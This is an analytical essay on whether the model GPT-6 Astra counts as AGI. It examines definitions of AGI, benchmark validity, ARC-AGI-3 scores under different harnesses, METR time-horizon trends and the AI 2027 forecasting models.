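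Human tests work partly because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so a short test is informative about abilities it leaves out. Machines may not follow this pattern, which is a deeper problem with using these tests on them. Bender would object to measuring machine intelligence at all, because she regards intelligence as an ill-defined idea with roots in race science, and a single score for it as part of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so even 100% would not settle whether a system meets OpenAI's economic definition.

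### Is Astra AGI?

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, and concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The older proposals include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and the coffee test, which Astra cannot take without a body because it requires making coffee in a stranger's home.

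The scores OpenAI reported for Astra vary a lot between tests. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. As 吴 observes, Astra does best when the rules are clear and the answer is checkable. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so any verdict on AGI also depends on whether we judge the model alone or the model with its software.

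Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* answers yes. The consultancy had already published its criteria in August 2025, so it can't be accused of fitting its definition to the product. It found that Astra builds its own tools, learns within a session and can clarify a user's goals, though unreliably. But Forrester's lowest grade of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for something called general.

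The table applies the main definitions to this evidence.

| Standard | Main requirement | Evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of requests in language | Handles them | Yes, like the first language models |
| Forrester, lowest stage | Tool-building, learning and collaboration under supervision | Meets the thresholds, some only just | Yes |
| Imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably, but no direct data |
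| OpenAI's charter | Beating people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not on this evidence |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Matching the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks | Excellent at mathematics, uneven at office work | Too little data |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Original scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | No score, but memory is a likely obstacle |
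| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | None | No data |

The entry on memory is an inference. Forrester noted that what Astra learned during the ARC games disappeared when the run ended, and Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting memory. A harness that stored notes permanently might change the answer. There is also no data on whether Astra meets Huang's own criterion from March, creating a billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Astra could do it in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone builds such a company with an AI model.

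### From "ill-defined" to "not near"

The lack of an exact threshold for AGI doesn't mean that AGI is far off. Researchers can still track AI's progress and estimate when it will reach a particular level of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale, and GPT-5's overall score was more than double GPT-4's, though both models scored zero for long-term memory. Both results are relevant to a forecast, wherever the threshold for AGI is set.

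Huxiu makes the opposite mistake when it argues that AGI hasn't arrived because its arrival would have ended the dispute. People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing however good the machines get. The disagreement does suggest that Astra is a borderline case, since nobody argues about a machine that fails every standard in the table, such as a pocket calculator.

AI can also have major consequences before people agree on a definition of AGI. Writing about education in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but he thinks a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfies everyone's idea of AGI.

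Forecasters can avoid much of the difficulty of defining AGI by naming specific abilities instead. "AGI by 2030" might become "by the end of 2030, a model will remember a correction for six months and apply it without a reminder", or "will complete 90% of AutomationBench unaided". This is close to the specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, so critics of the term and people with short timelines could both accept it. But developers can train for any published list, or use a different system for each item, and then the forecast no longer tests generality. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". A useful forecast therefore needs varied tasks, one system that does them all, and criteria fixed in advance.

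Fixing the criteria early also protects sceptics from the charge of moving the goalposts. Forrester makes this charge against Marcus, who helped to write the Hendrycks definition and then answered Huang with a harder list of ten tasks. But Marcus had agreed on that list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, in December 2024, before the definition existed. Sceptics who say only that AGI is not near can't defend themselves this way, and should name an ability they expect AI still to lack on a given date.

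## Do high benchmark scores show general ability?

Naming an ability in advance only helps if the test measures that ability. Researchers call the degree to which it does so construct validity. When a law graduate passes a bar exam, the examiners can assume she has abilities they never tested, such as remembering what a client told her last week and noticing when a document is missing, because almost everyone who can pass the exam can do those things. A language model might get a higher mark without being able to do either, so its pass doesn't show that it can practise law.

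Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well academic benchmarks meet this standard. The team, led from the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 papers published by six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about the ability being tested, the task, the scoring method and the paper's claims. For example, GSM8K, a popular benchmark, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

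Nearly all of the 445 papers had at least one weakness. Although 78% defined the ability they were testing, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 43% reused data from older benchmarks. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and anything after 2024. It is good evidence of careless habits in the field, but it can't show whether a particular score for Astra is misleading.

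### How a score can mislead

The best-known problem is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, so a right answer may have been memorised. Contamination happens even when developers act in good faith, because people post test questions online. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K's, so some of their success on GSM8K was probably recall.

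Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but developers can still generate a huge number of practice questions of the same type and train the model to be very good at that type. High scores on exams written for people can also be misleading. For example, the setters of a maths contest that bans calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will cope with awkward ones.

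Only 16% of the papers in the Oxford review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. A rival that scores 74% may be no better. Error bars matter a lot when a company announces a two-point lead, though they hardly matter when a score jumps from 1% to 99%.

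### From puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI series is the most serious attempt to build a test that systems can't master through practice alone. François Chollet set out the theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates skill from intelligence and defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, they have equal skill but the first has learned more efficiently. By this definition, a machine with unlimited practice could be superb at everything in its training and still not very intelligent. Chollet added that he was not offering the "one true" definition.

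ARC-AGI-1, from the same year, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. People spend about 30 seconds on each one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the series.

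For years, AI systems scored low on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The winners of a 2020 contest got about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% that year and that GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. During the 2024 contest the record rose from 33% to 55.5%. A leading technique was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's examples before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

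ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, and people needed about five minutes to solve one. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each could be solved. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026)). By Christmas, the start-up Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code to score 75% on the public puzzles (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025)). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, according to ARC Prize's running table of scores, *Results*. That December, four contest teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize on hidden puzzles, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026* (2026)).

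The foundation thinks practice explains part of this. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the number 3 for green, as ARC does, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The report concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training, and that developers had probably, by accident or on purpose, trained on so many similar puzzles that the model had little left to adapt to. In this year's contest, a tiny model with 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, yet its score is higher than the 24% that won the contest a year earlier (on a different set of puzzles). Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87% on this year's public leaderboard with an open model more than 2,000 times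 the size of the tiny one, and put the result down to many separate engineering choices.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A small in-house studio designed the games to be unlike existing video games and unlike each other, and rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

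### What "human level" means in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play. Ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it on first sight. For many games, six or more people did. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score about 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a lower human figure, but the rule for choosing games makes an average well below 100% likely.

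Scoring follows Chollet's definition by rewarding efficiency. For each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is the median among people who completed that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap stops one very fast level from inflating the total, and later levels count for more, since the first is close to a tutorial. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

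Scores on the public games mean very little. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of about 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had existing Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They also reran the lower-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. Harnesses that help with one game can be useless on another. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

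### Astra's two scores

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the private games. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a sceptical post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score scandalous for a model that was helping to settle open problems in mathematics. OpenAI was also puzzled and examined the foundation's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

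So the low score partly reflected the harness. Construct validity is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because a failure can be as misleading as a success. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* had described the foundation's study of 160 failed runs by two earlier models, and some of those errors may have been memory failures caused by the harness. Chollet accepted OpenAI's point and told The Decoder that general-purpose settings open to every customer were fair, provided testers reported the settings and the cost.

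The ARC Prize Foundation therefore ran GPT-6 Astra both ways in September and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

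More strikingly, with the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes everyone who gave up, so it is harder to beat than the median person who tried. Astra also wrote itself notes in a dense shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

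The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and it partly tests how well a model judges what is worth writing down. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and under the foundation's minimal conditions Astra still scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 had two months before. A headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore too harsh. But OpenAI's launch page was also misleading, because it gave the 99.9% without the 62.7%.

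Later models show the same gap. These figures come from ARC Prize's table and Faisal's report of the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Brockman's claim that the benchmark is saturated is right for the second column, where less than three points separate the four models. In the first column the spread is more than 30 points, and the models rank in a different order. Small differences in that column also deserve some caution, because Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness with reasoning switched off but 17.5% on the low reasoning setting. That result is odd enough that repeated runs would be desirable.

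### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and says Astra surpassed human parity on the benchmark's own measure. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Most jobs aren't like that, and many require workers to decide what counts as finished.

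*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, raises a related worry about Chollet's whole approach, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Developers may also have practised on home-made games between March and September, as the foundation believes they did with puzzles. The private games differ enough from the public ones to make this harder, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra.

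In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the same day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and a genuine advance. He was delighted by the shorthand notes because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He also wrote that success on ARC did not prove AGI, and predicted plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

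People in the industry understandably find this exasperating, because if critics can always write another test, no score will ever count against them. The foundation's first test was a set of grid puzzles. When models solved those, it made harder ones, and when models began to solve the harder ones, it switched to games. Models have now solved the games too, and the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Its technical report describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

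In its defence, the foundation says it learned something from each version. On version 1, bigger models barely raised scores for four years, then models that reasoned before answering raised them a great deal, so the test showed which change of method mattered. Version 2 showed test designers that keeping questions hidden isn't enough when they closely resemble the public ones. Before launching version 3, the foundation's staff expected that an AI able to solve a game would still need much more trial and error than a person, but Astra didn't, and they plainly acknowledged that their prediction was wrong.

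I find this defence persuasive for ARC Prize, which fixed its scoring rule in advance and reported the embarrassing result prominently. It is much weaker for anyone who cited the 7.8% in July as evidence of a deep flaw in language models and then dismissed the 99.9% in September, because if the first figure was informative about intelligence, the second was too.

The speed at which successive versions were beaten is better evidence for the believers than any single score. Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 at most fifteen months, and version 3 a little over five months. That suggests that designers are running out of things that ordinary people pick up quickly and models can't. Money may explain some of the speed-up, since a test attracts more effort as it becomes famous and tends to be beaten sooner. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that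 had changed their priorities to work on the benchmark, and had heard from several large laboratories with teams on it.

ARC-AGI-4 could strengthen the complaint. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Most people who come to a testing centre in San Francisco can't produce such ideas on demand. If untrained people can do the new tasks, the series will still be measuring the same gap. But if only gifted inventors can, the foundation will have replaced the ordinary person with a much higher standard, and a machine that fails may still be as capable as most people.

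The launch of version 4 will also provide an unusually clean test of the sceptics' claim that high scores come from training to the test. No model reached even 1% when version 3 came out. Developers will have had no chance to practise on version 4 if their models' training ended before anyone outside the foundation had seen it. If such models matched untrained people within days of the launch, using only general-purpose settings, the sceptics' claim would be much harder to defend.

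The believers' position can also be tested. Independent designers could write games that people find about as easy as the current ones, but with different controls, a different kind of display and an element of chance. Melanie Mitchell tests models this way, by altering problems they have apparently solved. If models that now score 99% dropped to a small fraction of the human level, they would have learned the format of the current games rather than a general way of learning. A modest drop would be harder to interpret, because people also do worse when the controls change, so the designers would need to test people on both versions. Long real-world projects are another check, and the models' record on them is much more mixed.

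## Can trend lines be extended to AGI?

Percentage scores make poor trend lines because they stop being informative once a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 nears saturation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a scale with no upper limit. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's graph climbs steeply from one generation of models to the next and is probably the best-known evidence for short timelines. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

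### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used tasks that take people from a second to 16 hours.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the tasks.

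Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks of that length.

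METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would. Completing many short tasks also does not give a model a long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

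*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the trend since 2019.

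### From 27 hours to a working year

Suppose that AGI has to be able to complete a project that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so the horizon has to double about 6.2 times. This would take about 22 months, until September 2028, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 43 months, until June 2030, if it doubles every seven months.

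Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target, but if doubling stays steady, the choice has only a modest effect on the projected date. A target ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or a year at the faster pace. Similarly, if today's true horizon were 13.5 hours instead of 27, the date would slip by one doubling. This is a strength of the method, so showing that METR's figures are out by a factor of two does little to undermine the projected date.

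The calculation is much more vulnerable if the pace changes, or if progress on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to other work.

### How reliability changes the figures

According to a passage in the discussion around *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a piece in Gary Marcus's newsletter, a system that succeeds half the time can be transformative if a person checks everything, because the user keeps the successes and throws away the rest. If the output goes straight to a customer, the same system is a disaster, and the passage puts the necessary success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

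The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to convert between success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that a long task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that the chance of failure is the same in each hour of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive element, with the time horizon as its half-life:

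P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, or about 8.7 hours when h is 27 hours. At 99%, the multiplier is 0.0145, so the horizon is about 23 minutes.

These figures belong to Ord's 2025 model, and he has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", because the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. For a given 50% horizon, this shortens the horizons at higher success rates, because if failures cluster near the start, even a short task carries a good deal of risk. One analysis that Zhao cites replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^κ and puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With κ at 0.7, a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 5.3 hours at 80% and only 4 minutes at 99%. The original METR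 data also show a steeper drop than Ord's first model predicts. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show which account is right. If some tasks are easy for a model and others are hard, the hard ones will mostly fail early, so the attempts that last a long time will mostly be at easy tasks. The combined results will then make agents look less likely to fail the further they get, even if the failure rate within each task never changes. METR's own data show how uneven the tasks are. Of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. For an employer who can learn which tasks are which, that is much better than a 50% chance of success on every job.

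Zhao also tested whether a long task is equivalent to a series of short ones. In four experiments on two openly available models, he compared the same steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy even on the opening steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that multiplying the success rates of a year-long project's parts may be an unreliable way to predict performance on the whole project.

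Despite this, the trend can still be extrapolated, provided that horizons at high reliability also keep doubling. The table uses Ord's constant failure rate to calculate how long it would take for a model to reach a 2,000-hour horizon, starting from a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability.

| Required success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
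| 80% | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 99% | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

Requiring 99% reliability therefore delays the date by less than two years at the current pace. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But it doesn't publish a 99% horizon, so the bottom row depends on a trend that nobody has measured. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

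### The objections to METR's graph

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were early critics. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they granted that some of METR's work made sense but argued that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much. METR had studied software tasks, but its announcement spread through social media and into the *Financial Times* as a statement about AI in general.

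METR largely agrees about the limits of its tasks. It says that a long horizon does not mean an AI can do every kind of intellectual work of that length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its follow-up study of other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels. If horizons double every 3.6 months in every field, a field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings, or three years, behind. The delay would be longer if other fields progressed more slowly, and there is some reason to think they will. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because they can practise on tasks whose results can be checked.

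Messiness is a related problem, because most real jobs are open-ended. In the original study, no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. *Against the METR graph* uses this finding to argue against the popular reading. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 30% figure is only of historical interest. METR still accepts the general point, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. In its November update, METR said that models had designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

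Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. He found that, at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both measures grew at the same speed, office work would lag behind the benchmark by about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

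That is the strongest evidence against reading METR's trend as a forecast of ordinary work, but it has weaknesses. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of other tests instead of taking them from METR, and four months is a short time to measure growth. Staff may also give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

The human timings raise a different doubt. METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new employee, and METR says that professionals who already knew it would probably be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to include failed attempts and uncertainty about the timings. This changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of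 2.3 in just over four months. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could affect the doubling time itself.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases were tenfold. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI was close to regular, so the finding affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part.

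The shortage of long tasks has been harder to dismiss. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original graph had just 14 tasks in one part of its range, where tasks take humans a few hours. Most of these were security puzzles or machine-learning problems of a published type, which developers could easily train for. By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in METR's set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, added that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed rather than measured.

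With so few hard tasks, METR's own choices also began to affect the results. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. METR responded with the new tasks behind the 27-hour figure, which make that figure more credible than a similar one from the old set would have been.

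### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Eli Lifland and colleagues supported it with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One version of their model extended METR's trend, using the current horizon, a guess at the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and a doubling time. They ran many simulations, drawing each value from a range. Another version started from the date when AI would saturate a research benchmark and added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Both versions allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

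Much of the weight in the trend version went to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The total for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. It passes a million working years about two months earlier.

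In a critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the result. On current figures, the superexponential curve starts at 27 hours and reaches 2,000 hours in about 17 months. If the best AI could manage only tasks that take a person one second, the curve would still reach 2,000 hours in 33 months, whereas steady doubling would take 82. Starting with a model nearly 100,000 times worse would therefore delay the forecast by only about 16 months, which is too little for a method meant to extrapolate from present ability.

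Such a curve wasn't needed to fit the historical data either. METR had fitted several curves to data from 2019 to March 2025, and a steady exponential matched much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

Lifland and colleagues accepted some of titotal's technical corrections but still defended the assumption that the trend will accelerate. They argued that an AI needs many new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but few to go from one-year projects to two-year ones. They also argued that an AI able to match people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. These are reasonable grounds to expect some acceleration, and the trend has sped up since 2024. But they don't justify a figure of 10%, or show that the shortening has already begun.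 People also fail at long projects, so an AI exactly as good as a person might still have a finite horizon on METR's scale.

### The revised model and its dates

The group replaced the original with a more detailed AI Futures Model in December 2025. It forecasts an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The dates have since moved several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because recent models had kept up the fast trend. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a judgement that could not be derived from a trend.

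By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become openly critical of their group's own method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and forecasters still disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI.

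Their simplest version starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that present uplift was 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, which at five months each leads to May 2028. But the starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in a survey, while METR measured at most 1.2 in an experiment and thought that figure too low. Changing only the starting value moves the date to September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and to May 2029 for 1.2.

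The full forecasts differed even more. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance of it coming after October 2070. By then, the group had found that events were moving more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted.

Three months later they moved their forecasts sharply in the other direction, towards earlier dates. METR had spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. On 10 November all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as an AI that would make a company willing to dismiss all its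 human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The new dates depend heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, the same 80% share gives a multiplier of only about 1.2.

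The group's use of the estimate also deserves some caution. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a multiplier of 1.7 by November at less than 4%. The group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case its fastest runs are not a safe guide to what comes next. The group looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. It also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't rest on the filtered model alone.

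### Trends without a theory

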